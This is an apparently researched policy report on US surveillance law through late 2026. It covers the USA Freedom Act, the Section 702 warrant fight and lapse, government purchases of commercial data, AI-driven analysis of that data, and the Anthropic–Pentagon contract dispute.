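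For newer matters, the law has gone back to its 1998 wording. The FBI can seek records only from transport carriers such as airlines, and from hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. It must also have specific facts suggesting that the person the records are about is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI has not identified any orders under the 1998 wording in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

The savings clause is not used much either. The FISA Court issued six orders under it in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, compared with 61 in the last full year before the lapse. But the three orders in 2025 produced records involving 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, more than four times the 2024 figure. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that the selection term for two of those orders was something other than an individual, an account or a personal device,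 but did not say what it was.

### How much the NSA gave up

Supporters called the USA Freedom Act the largest reform of intelligence powers in decades, with good reason. The government lost its daily feed of nearly every American's calls, and judges replaced NSA officials in deciding whose contacts to trace. The ban on bulk collection also covers more than phone records. The FISA Court's reading of "relevant" could equally have justified collecting other kinds of records, and in November 2013 newspapers reported that the CIA was using Section 215 to collect international money transfers in bulk. The act also applied the ban, with no expiry date, to national security letters, which are FBI demands for records that don't require a judge's approval, and to orders for recording in real time who is contacting whom.

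Skeptics reply that Congress banned something the NSA could easily do without. The Associated Press reported in March 2015 that some NSA officials had wanted to end the phone program even before Snowden's leaks, because it cost too much for what it produced. The intelligence agencies had endorsed Leahy's bill in 2014, and *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the call-records power as a concession to win their support. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when bulk collection began, joked in June 2015 about how little the agency had lost after two years of scandal, summing up the reform as "Cool!"

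The skeptics' argument helps explain why the bill could pass and why nobody fought very hard for the replacement program in 2020. It is less convincing as a reason to discount the ban itself, because agencies do not usually give up a database when an outside panel finds it useless, and the government defended this one in court until the week it closed.

No public evidence shows that the NSA has found another way to collect domestic call records in bulk, although the agencies did turn to other sources after a different program ended. The NSA stopped collecting Americans' email metadata in bulk under FISA in 2011, and an internal document that *The New York Times* obtained in 2015 explained that other legal powers, including collection abroad, could meet some of the same needs. For phone records, the FBI can still use national security letters. It made about 29,200 requests through them in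 2025, 7,519 of which sought more than basic subscriber details about 1,962 Americans and US residents. But each request has to name its subject, and collection abroad will pick up few local calls. Local and other domestic calls made up the vast majority of the old database.

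## Section 702 and the proposed warrant requirement

Section 702 surveillance grew from 89,138 targets in 2013, when Snowden exposed the program, to nearly 350,000 in 2025, according to Elizabeth Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's liberty and national security program. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024 and rejected a warrant requirement both times. In June 2026 the law lapsed, mainly because of a dispute over a presidential appointment. Reformers had waited years for a deadline that would force a bargain, but the collection continued after the law lapsed.

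### How an American's email ends up in an FBI search

Suppose the NSA wants to read the email of a shipping agent in Istanbul because it expects him to discuss arms exports. An analyst writes down why the agency believes he is a foreigner abroad whose messages are likely to contain foreign intelligence. The government then gives his email address to his US provider, which must hand over his messages. One of them is from a carpet importer in Cleveland asking where her container is.

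The government may not target the agent as a pretext for reading the woman's mail, a practice known as reverse targeting. But her message still goes into the NSA's database, and if the agent is relevant to an open FBI national security investigation, the FBI gets a copy. In 2025, the FBI received data on about 3 percent of targets, or roughly 10,600 (ODNI 2026). The agencies can generally keep unreviewed messages for five years after the certification expires, and the FBI can keep some that it has reviewed for fifteen.

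Three years later, an FBI agent looking into the woman for another reason types her address into the system and reads her email. To get the same email from her provider, the FBI would have needed a judge's order based on probable cause. Critics call this a backdoor search, and the agencies call it a US-person query, where "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents and some organizations. An official must have specific grounds to expect the query to turn up foreign intelligence. Until 2024, the FBI could also search purely for evidence of a crime.

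Nobody outside the government knows how many Americans' messages are in the database. Members of Congress began asking for an estimate in 2011. According to Goitein, the Obama administration agreed to provide one in early 2017, but the Trump administration broke that promise and the Biden administration did not revive it. She estimates that the program collects close to a billion communications a year in total, extrapolating roughly from a 2011 figure of 250 million and the growth in targets since.

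### Counting the searches

For years the FBI also resisted saying how often it searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. It began keeping proper records only after Congress and the FISA Court forced it to. The figures below come from ODNI's yearly reports, including the one for 2022, which recalculated earlier years. Each FBI year runs from December to November, and the later reports give only the number of different search terms.

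| Year | FBI: all searches | FBI: different terms | CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center: different terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 | 7,282 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 | 8,406 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The 2021 peak is misleading. About 1.9 million of those searches looked for possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign, which CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* identifies as SolarWinds, a Russian operation that spread through widely used network software. The FBI ran them in batches, and its systems count every search in a batch as a search for an American if the batch contains even one American.

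Much of the drop in searches after 2021 came from a change to a software default. Until summer 2021, agents who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI now requires them to opt in, and to get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 searches or more. ODNI says the opt-in was meant to stop people from searching the data without realizing it, so a large share of the earlier searches were probably accidental.

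The figure for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount. In September 2024, Justice Department lawyers told the FISA Court about a tool that let agents pick from a list of people who had been in contact with a target and then read their messages. The FBI had not classed this as a search, so it had not counted these searches and presumably had not applied the approval rules to them. The reported number rose by about a third in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase.

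### The end of "about" collection and the 2018 renewal

The strongest limit on Section 702 since 2013 came from the FISA Court. The NSA's upstream collection used to include messages that merely mentioned a target's address. If the woman in Cleveland had emailed the Istanbul agent's address to her accountant in Akron, the NSA could have collected that message, even though both were in Ohio. Because this "about" collection pulled in purely domestic mail, the court barred analysts in 2011 from searching upstream data for Americans. In October 2016 the government admitted that analysts had been breaking the rule far more often than it had previously disclosed. The court put off approving the next certifications, and in April 2017 the NSA gave up "about" collection and said it would delete most of the upstream data it held.

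Congress later restricted the practice by law. In 2018 it required the government to notify Congress and wait thirty days before restarting the practice, and in 2024 it banned it. On the public evidence this is a lasting constraint, and it exists because the court could withhold an approval that the agency needed every year.

The warrant requirement has a longer and less successful history. In June 2014, a year after the leaks, the House voted 293 to 123 to forbid warrantless searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, in an amendment to the defense spending bill. It did so again in 2015, by 255 to 174, but negotiators dropped the amendment from the final law both times. A third attempt failed by 198 to 222 in June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub.

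Section 702 came up for renewal at the end of 2017. On 11 January 2018 the House voted 183 to 233 against a substitute bill from Justin Amash that contained a warrant requirement. It then passed a six-year renewal by 256 to 164. The Senate got exactly the 60 votes it needed to end debate and passed the bill by 65 to 34.

The 2018 law gave reformers a narrow version of the warrant requirement they wanted. It required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading the results of a search for an American in a criminal investigation unrelated to national security. Goitein told the Senate that the FBI never complied with this rule in the six years it was in force, and EPIC, a privacy research group, drew the same conclusion from ODNI's figures.

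### Misuse by the FBI and the tied vote of 2024

In May 2023 the government released an April 2022 FISA Court opinion that showed how poorly the FBI had followed its other rules. The conservative group Citizens for Renewing America (2021) used the opinion's main figure, more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, in its campaign for a warrant requirement. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the searches took place between 2020 and early 2022 and involved Black Lives Matter protesters, people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 Capitol riot, and crime victims. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, repeats a Brennan Center tally that includes 141 of the protesters and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

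The FBI ran millions of searches in those years, so most did not break the rules, and many of the improper ones may have been more careless than malicious. But the opinion, unlike Snowden's documents, described thousands of victims, and the choice of targets gave both parties a grievance. Republicans could point to the searches for Capitol rioters and Democrats to the searches for protesters, and members of Congress learned that the FBI had searched for some of them too.

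Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, but Congress extended it to April 2024 in the annual defense bill. On 10 April, Donald Trump, then a candidate, posted "KILL FISA", and 19 House Republicans blocked their party's renewal bill from being debated. Speaker Mike Johnson cut the proposed renewal from five years to two to win them back.

Two days later the House voted on an amendment from Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, to require a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. It made exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented and for certain searches for malicious software. The amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. It was supported by 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats and opposed by 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats. Johnson, who as Speaker seldom votes, voted against it. The House then passed the renewal by 273 to 147.

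One more vote in the House would not have made the warrant requirement law, because the Senate rejected Democrat Dick Durbin's milder version by 42 to 50. Durbin's version would have let officials search without a warrant but required one to read the results. The Senate passed the renewal by 60 to 34, just after the old deadline, and Joe Biden signed it on 20 April.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) turned many of the FBI's recent changes into law. Agents must opt in to searching Section 702 data, get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American, and write down the facts that justify the search. A search for a politician or a journalist needs the deputy director's approval. The act repealed the court-order rule that the FBI had ignored and replaced it with a ban, with exceptions, on searching solely for evidence of a crime.

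The 2024 reauthorization also expanded the program. Foreign intelligence now includes information on the international drug trade, and officials can search the data to vet any foreigner being processed for travel to the United States. The FISA Court refused the first certification covering the drug trade in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information well enough, and approved an amended one that April.

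The most disputed change concerns which companies the government can compel to help. The old definition covered phone companies, email services, cloud providers and other communications businesses. The new one adds any service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but read literally, the wording still covers a landlord who runs the Wi-Fi in an office building. Senator Ron Wyden tried to remove the expanded definition and lost by 34 to 58. Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow it later. Reformers were still asking for a narrower definition in 2026.

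### The arguments over a warrant

The agencies argue that the government obtained the carpet importer's email lawfully, so looking through its own files is not another search. Reformers reply that the collection was lawful without a warrant only because nobody was targeting her, so the government should not be able to target her afterwards in the database without one. In 2019 a federal appeals court, hearing the case of a Brooklyn resident convicted of trying to support terrorists, held that queries must be reasonable in their own right under the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025 the trial judge in the same case ruled that such queries normally require a warrant, but she let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the FBI has continued to search without warrants.

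Christopher Wray, who directed the FBI until early 2025, objected to a warrant rule on operational grounds, saying that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they could show probable cause. Officials have warned that such a rule could make them "turn a blind eye to threat information" they already hold. If a suspected terrorist abroad exchanges emails with somebody in Ohio, agents want to find out quickly whether that person is an accomplice, a relative or a potential victim. Reformers answer that the Constitution is supposed to keep the government out of people's mail when it lacks probable cause, and that the exception for emergencies would cover an imminent attack.

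Victims are a harder case for the reformers because the FBI cannot show probable cause that a hacked water company has done anything wrong. It could ask the company for consent, but that takes time and might not be practical with 1.9 million search terms. Still, these searches are a small part of the recent total. The FBI began recording its purposes in January 2025. Over that year it used 786 terms mainly to protect the person concerned and 3,934, more than half of the 7,413 total, to look up a subject or target of an investigation.

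The agencies also say that the courts could not cope. If the FBI had needed a separate application for each of its 7,413 terms, the FISA Court would have received about twenty times as many applications as it did in 2024. Durbin's version would have required far fewer, because the FBI would have needed permission only to read results. According to the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), fewer than four in ten of these searches return anything, so fewer than 3,000 would have needed permission, before any exceptions. That would still be a heavy load, and the agencies would probably give up on many of the searches instead of applying.

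Both sides use the fall in FBI searches as evidence. The fact sheet reports a 94 percent drop since 2022 and a compliance rate of 98.9 percent, which supporters of the program take as proof that internal rules work. Reformers conclude that the FBI never needed most of its earlier searches. They also point out that the compliance rate can only cover searches the FBI knows about, and the untracked tool of 2024 is a good reason to doubt that it knows about all of them. The Justice Department's inspector general found fewer violations in 2025 but thought it was too soon to call the problem solved. The FBI's record is also a problem for reformers, because the agency ignored a narrow court-order rule for six years and might not follow a broader one.

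Much of the public case for Section 702 has little to do with warrants. The government says that more than 60 percent of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on it, and CSIS credits it with identifying the hackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and recovering most of the ransom. These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, which the proposed warrant requirement would allow, but they don't show how often searches for Americans mattered.

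### A year of short extensions

The two-year renewal put the next deadline on 20 April 2026, under a Republican president whom most Democrats distrusted. Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025) quoted Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, as saying in December that it was "important to get the warrant requirement". Trump no longer wanted to "KILL FISA". He wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes, and said the military "desperately needs" the law, in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*.

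Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one, and Congress extended Section 702 for ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). The bill had no warrant requirement. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, objected that its safeguards relied on the administration to report on itself. House leaders had added a ban on a Federal Reserve digital dollar to win over conservatives, although John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already refused to accept the ban.

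That left one day before the deadline. On 30 April the Senate agreed by voice vote to a 45-day extension, and the House passed it by 261 to 111. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Wyden backed it in return for a promise about a classified opinion, which the FISA Court had issued on 17 March when it renewed the program's certifications. Wyden had been warning colleagues that the government was abusing the program under a "secret interpretation" of the law. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and the Republican Tom Cotton, signed a letter saying that they expected the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days, in time for the debate.

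The administration did not publish the opinion, which was still secret when the law lapsed and remained so in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Cotton and Warner could ask for the document but had no power to release it, so Wyden had traded his support for a promise that depended on the administration.

### The Pulte appointment and the lapse

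At the start of June, Cotton's three-year renewal seemed to have Warner's support. Then, on 2 June, Trump chose Bill Pulte to be acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal agency that oversees mortgage finance, had no intelligence experience, and had referred several of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department for mortgage fraud. As acting director, he would have overseen the agencies that search Section 702 data. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a longstanding supporter of the program, compared this to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old".

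Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Early on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Seven Republicans voted no, including Rand Paul and Mike Lee, who had long wanted stronger privacy protections. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans against it and seven Democrats in favor, and left for recess. Hours later, Trump announced that he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor in New York, as the permanent director. Section 702 expired the next night.

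The warrant dispute had taken up the spring and left Congress no room for further delay, but it was not the only cause of the lapse. Warner and Himes wanted the program back and were voting to protest Pulte's appointment, so it would be a mistake for a forecaster to count June 2026 as a victory for surveillance reform.

### Why collection continued

A 2008 rule kept existing approvals in force after the lapse. It also covers directives, the government's instructions to companies to hand over a target's messages. The FISA Court had renewed the certifications on 17 March 2026, five weeks before the original deadline. Collection could therefore continue until 17 March 2027, and the companies still had to help and were still protected from lawsuits.

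Supporters of renewal had warned for weeks that the program would "go dark". Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quoted Himes saying that the theory behind continued collection had "never been tested in court", and reported that Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of his committee, wondered whether the companies would still feel protected. But the FISA Court had already ruled on a very similar question. Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under a temporary forerunner of Section 702, and the court ruled that the directive was still valid even though the law had expired in February 2008. Congress has strengthened the rule since. A company that refuses can face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). If a company had refused in the summer of 2026, the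 dispute would probably have gone to the same court in secret.

A sunset gives reformers leverage when the other side loses something if the deadline passes. The lapse of Section 215 in 2015 gave them that leverage, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act within two days. At the June 2026 deadline, the administration lost almost nothing. It could reject a warrant requirement, let the date pass and try again later, while members who voted no had to defend themselves against the charge that they had endangered the country.

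This was awkward for the Brennan Center's campaign. Its lawyers told members of Congress that collection would continue, so that nobody would vote for a bad bill for fear of a lapse. Their reassurance also showed the administration that it could do without a bill for nine months.

On 6 June, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to have the agencies find other ways to watch the targets they might lose. If necessary, the agencies were to draft an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would be a clear case of substitution, requested by the legislators who oversee the agencies. An order could expand collection overseas fairly easily, but it would be much harder to use one to authorize the collection inside the United States that FISA regulates, which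 is where the US companies hold the data.

The real deadline is therefore 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then need an individual order based on probable cause for almost every target whose messages it wanted to collect inside the country. The FISA Court's individual orders covered 606 targets in 2025, and Section 702 covered 577 times as many. Most Section 702 targets could not move to individual orders even if the court had the staff, because many are not agents of a foreign power as FISA defines the term.

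### The defense bill and the next Congress

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, starting in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told *The Hill* that Congress should act before then because the next Congress would produce "a very different 702." The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill.

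Congress used this route in December 2023, when it extended Section 702 in the defense bill, as IAPP's *US lawmakers agree to temporary FISA Section 702 extension within NDAA* reported. Members seldom vote down a bill that funds the military, and a small group of negotiators writes the final text, so there would be no separate vote on a warrant. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked the negotiators to keep Section 702 out of the final text.

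Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. He has some reason to think so. The House tied on a warrant requirement in 2024, when 126 Democrats voted against it while their own party ran the FBI, and many of them may feel differently about searches under Trump. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee supported the reformers, and a federal court had ruled in their favor. Section 702 is one of the few surveillance powers with an expiry date, which is why Goitein called its expiration "a rare and vital opportunity" in January. If the defense bill passes without renewing Section 702, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certifications run out, and the administration will finally be under pressure to bargain.

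However, Himes and Warner still want a renewal, and they will have more power in the new majority. Trump could veto a bill with a warrant requirement, although he would then risk losing the program. Some Republicans who distrusted the FBI under Biden may trust it now, so fewer might vote for a warrant requirement than in 2024. Congress could also postpone the debate with a short extension in the defense bill, as it did in 2023.

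The negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and no outcome had emerged by 4 December.

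## Government purchases of personal data and their analysis by AI

The USA Freedom Act and Section 702 concern what the government can make a company hand over, and neither limits what it can buy. For example, a weather app can record a phone's location every few minutes and sell the record to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. Advertisers and the Defense Department can both buy that record from the broker. No judge reviews the purchase, because the broker is a willing seller. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the government buys location data, browsing histories, financial transactions, social media posts and records of app use, a much wider range than the call records that the NSA stopped collecting in bulk in 2015.

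### *Carpenter* and the argument for buying

A 1986 law bars phone companies and email providers from voluntarily giving their customers' records to the government. It lets them give the same records, though not the content of messages, to private businesses. The law does not cover most data brokers, so they can sell the records to government agencies. Critics call this the data broker loophole.

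In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made it harder for the government to demand location records. It held by five votes to four that obtaining even seven days of a person's cell phone location records was a search and normally required a warrant. The FBI, investigating a string of store robberies in Michigan and Ohio, had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. It used court orders that required less than probable cause. Those orders would probably have been enough under *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case about dialed numbers, because Carpenter had shared his location with the phone company. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the records amounted to "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence". He added that the court was not considering collection techniques that involved foreign affairs or national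 security.

In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended this protection to even short location histories, because one visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal.

Agencies read these cases as limits on what they can force companies to hand over. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress in January 2021 that *Carpenter* did not require a warrant to buy data for intelligence purposes. That statement appears in ODNI (2022), a report on purchased data that a panel of outside advisers wrote for Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence. The panel took no side on the law but suggested several ways to defend the DIA's position. The agency could argue that some purchased data, such as topographical maps, affects nobody's privacy. Other data may differ enough from the records in *Carpenter* that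 the rule in *Smith* still applies. Intelligence work may be a "special need" that excuses the government from getting a warrant. The seller may also be able to consent on the customer's behalf, as someone who shares a house can let the police in while the other occupant is out.

The special-need argument is the strongest for intelligence agencies. The FISA Court and its court of review accept that foreign intelligence collection can be reasonable without a warrant, as George Croner, a former NSA lawyer, emphasizes in CERL's *The clock is ticking on America's most important intelligence program* (2026). But the argument does not help an FBI agent investigating a robbery. The consent argument looks weak for every agency. If a company could waive its customers' rights by selling their records, it could presumably also do so by giving them away, and *Carpenter* would protect only the customers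 of companies that refused to hand records over.

The agencies' own practice suggests that bought location data is not harmless. ODNI has said in writing that the agencies will collect persistent location data under the parts of FISA that require probable cause. Yet the panel observed that the same type of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale.

### What the agencies have admitted

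ODNI released a partly declassified version of the panel's report in June 2023, in response to Senator Ron Wyden and a records request from EPIC (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). In unusually frank terms, the advisers wrote that no government would ever have been permitted to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had the same effect without government participation. They noted that purchased data could identify everyone who attended a protest. Removing names from such data gives little protection. In 2019, reporters at *The New York Times* needed only minutes to start identifying phone owners from a file of 50 billion location points from 12 million phones. They tracked President Trump's movements through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail.

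The intelligence agencies did not know how much of this data they held. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed, so the panel's first recommendation was that the agencies catalog what they were acquiring and how they used it. The panel did not want to put purchased data off limits, partly because foreign governments can buy it too. It also noted that location data can help the NSA check that a Section 702 target is abroad.

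The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said in 2021 that it was paying another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. The DIA moved data from inside the United States to a separate database, which staff could search only with the approval of lawyers, an oversight office and senior leaders. Staff had received approval five times in two and a half years. These rules seem to have limited searches, but the DIA set them itself and could remove them.

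In December 2023 the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, told Wyden in a letter that the agency bought records of internet connections within the United States, but not location data from phones it knew to be in the country. These records show which machines exchanged data and when, but not the content. Of the known purchases, this one most resembles the bulk metadata collection that Snowden exposed. It is weak evidence of substitution, though, because nothing public shows that the NSA bought the records to replace what it had lost. The evidence of substitution is much stronger in the case of *Carpenter*, because the DIA was receiving location data that police would need a warrant to demand, and it told Congress that the ruling did not apply to purchases.

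The FBI's position has changed. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the bureau had once bought location data derived from advertising but, to his knowledge, no longer did. In March 2026, according to Biometric Update, his successor Kash Patel told Wyden that "we do purchase commercially available information" and that it had produced valuable intelligence. Wyden took this as an admission that the FBI buys Americans' location data. Patel was answering a question about location data, but his answer was broader and did not mention location.

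Journalists also reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Just Security lists that story, along with reports that several military branches paid for a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Defense Department acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

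ODNI responded to the panel with its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which gives extra protection to "sensitive" purchased data. This includes any dataset with a substantial volume of identifiable information about Americans, or more than a trivial amount about such things as their health, religion, politics or pattern of life. The agency's head or a delegated senior official must approve the purchase and weigh its value against the risk to privacy. The agency must also consider whether the data needs enhanced safeguards, such as limits on who can search it.

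Just Security objects that the framework does not name location tracking as sensitive and lets each agency decide what a "substantial" volume is. The first objection may matter less than it seems, because months of someone's movements would almost certainly count as a pattern of life. The second is more serious because an agency that wants the data also judges how sensitive it is and which safeguards to apply, and no court reviews those decisions. A signed policy has since replaced the framework. It also requires agencies to report on their purchases, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*.

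In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the purchases, with statistics on sensitive data and some spending figures. Law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable, which Sherman (2026) criticizes in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*. The Intercept (2025) reported from contract documents that ODNI was also planning a single portal to make purchased data easier for intelligence agencies to use.

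### A bill that passed the House

Wyden and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. It would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying customer records and location data on people in the United States and on Americans abroad. To get the data, they would have needed whatever court order the law already required for demanding it from a phone company. The bill would also have barred agencies from passing on data that another agency had bought, and courts from admitting it as evidence.

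House leaders kept the bill limiting government purchases of personal data out of the Section 702 renewal in April 2024 and held a separate vote on it five days later. It passed on 17 April by 219 votes to 199, which was slightly more support than a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches had just received in a tied House vote. The Senate had to act on Section 702 that week because the law was about to expire. The purchasing bill had no such deadline, and the Senate never took it up.

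The Biden administration opposed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, arguing that American agencies would lose access to information that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy. That argument weakened a week after the House passed the bill, when Biden signed a law forbidding data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. Brokers can still sell through intermediaries, so foreign spies have probably not lost access altogether. But the argument also overlooks why people worry about their own government in particular. Unlike a foreign intelligence agency, it can arrest them, put them on a no-fly list or turn down their application for citizenship.

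In 2026 reformers tried again to limit purchases, this time by tying the limit to the deadline for renewing Section 702. Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act, whose sponsors included the Republican Mike Lee, combined limits on purchases with a warrant requirement for Section 702. Lee and Dick Durbin also reintroduced their SAFE Act, whose 2024 version had restricted purchases too. Croner, who opposes both bills, considers the new SAFE Act the same in all material respects. He focuses his criticism on the warrant requirement. He also objects to critics using every renewal to bring back ideas that Congress has already rejected, but a renewal is the only time Congress has to listen to them.

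### What AI adds

Most of these purchases began before language models could do much with the data. Software from companies such as Palantir already combined location, financial and other records into a picture of someone's daily routine. The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying in *AI and Spying*. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you met and what you bought, while one who spies on you bugs your house and reports what you said. Schneier argues that phones and credit cards made it cheap to put everyone under surveillance, but that spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them, which generative AI can now do.

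One person working full time would need about 83 years to listen to a million ten-minute conversations. Ten thousand copies of an AI model, working at the same speed, would finish in 17 hours. During the Vietnam War, the US Army needed about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights, antiwar and women's groups and keep files on at least 100,000 Americans. A government that used AI to do this today would need far fewer people, so there would be fewer who might refuse or leak.

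Schneier's argument applies most directly to words, such as the messages collected under Section 702 or the social media posts that agencies buy. Much of the analysis of location data and card payments was already automatic, but language models also help to link records. Older tools mostly needed a shared identifier, such as a phone number that appeared in two databases. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in a set of interviews that had been redacted to hide their identities. Models can also infer political views from text that does not state them. An analyst could get a list of the people in a dataset whom a model considers likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

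An AI model that searches this data for people planning violence would also flag innocent people. Suppose an agency holds data on 10 million people, of whom 100 are planning violence, and its model classifies 99 percent of people correctly. The model will flag 99 of the plotters, along with about 100,000 people who have done nothing. A better model would flag fewer innocent people, but when plotters are this rare, it would need extraordinary accuracy to flag none. Analysts are supposed to check the results, but an article in Just Security predicts that many will trust the model instead, partly because they may fear blame for missing a threat more than blame for a false alarm.

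ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) concedes that abundant data and better analytic tools can together raise significant privacy concerns, even when each piece of data seems harmless. It also calls purchased data "invaluable," citing commercial satellite images that helped the United States warn its allies of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. That example supports buying satellite images, but it does little to justify buying Americans' browsing histories.

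The rules on AI itself have become vaguer. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which had left agencies a lot of discretion but set out some safeguards. The new memorandum requires the use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law, and leaves the details to a framework due in September.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

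In early 2026 a contract dispute drew public attention to the use of AI to analyze personal data the government buys. Anthropic had a pilot contract under which the military used its AI model, Claude, on classified systems. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these prohibitions with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI-driven mass surveillance was legal, this was only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported.

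Purchased data seems to have been central to the disagreement. EPIC cites a *New York Times* story that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their location and web browsing. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no extra restriction was necessary because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. But the government does not count purchases as surveillance. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the government does not count programs such as Section 702 either, because they do not target Americans. Under those definitions, the Pentagon could use a model to analyze purchased data on the movements of millions of Americans and truthfully say that it was not conducting mass domestic surveillance.

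The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because voters can remove the officials who decide how the military uses its tools but have no say over a supplier's terms of service. However, elected officials had not decided much about purchased data either, and the bill that came closest to becoming law had died in the Senate.

Around the end of February the administration announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label shuts a supplier out of defense work, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes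 to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both cases concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither settled whether agencies may use AI to analyze bought data on Americans in bulk. In May, with that question still open, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, and it excluded the NSA from its contract, according to Tech Policy Press. The ban's effect depends on whether it covers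 purchased data. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of this work but did not stop the Pentagon from finding other suppliers.

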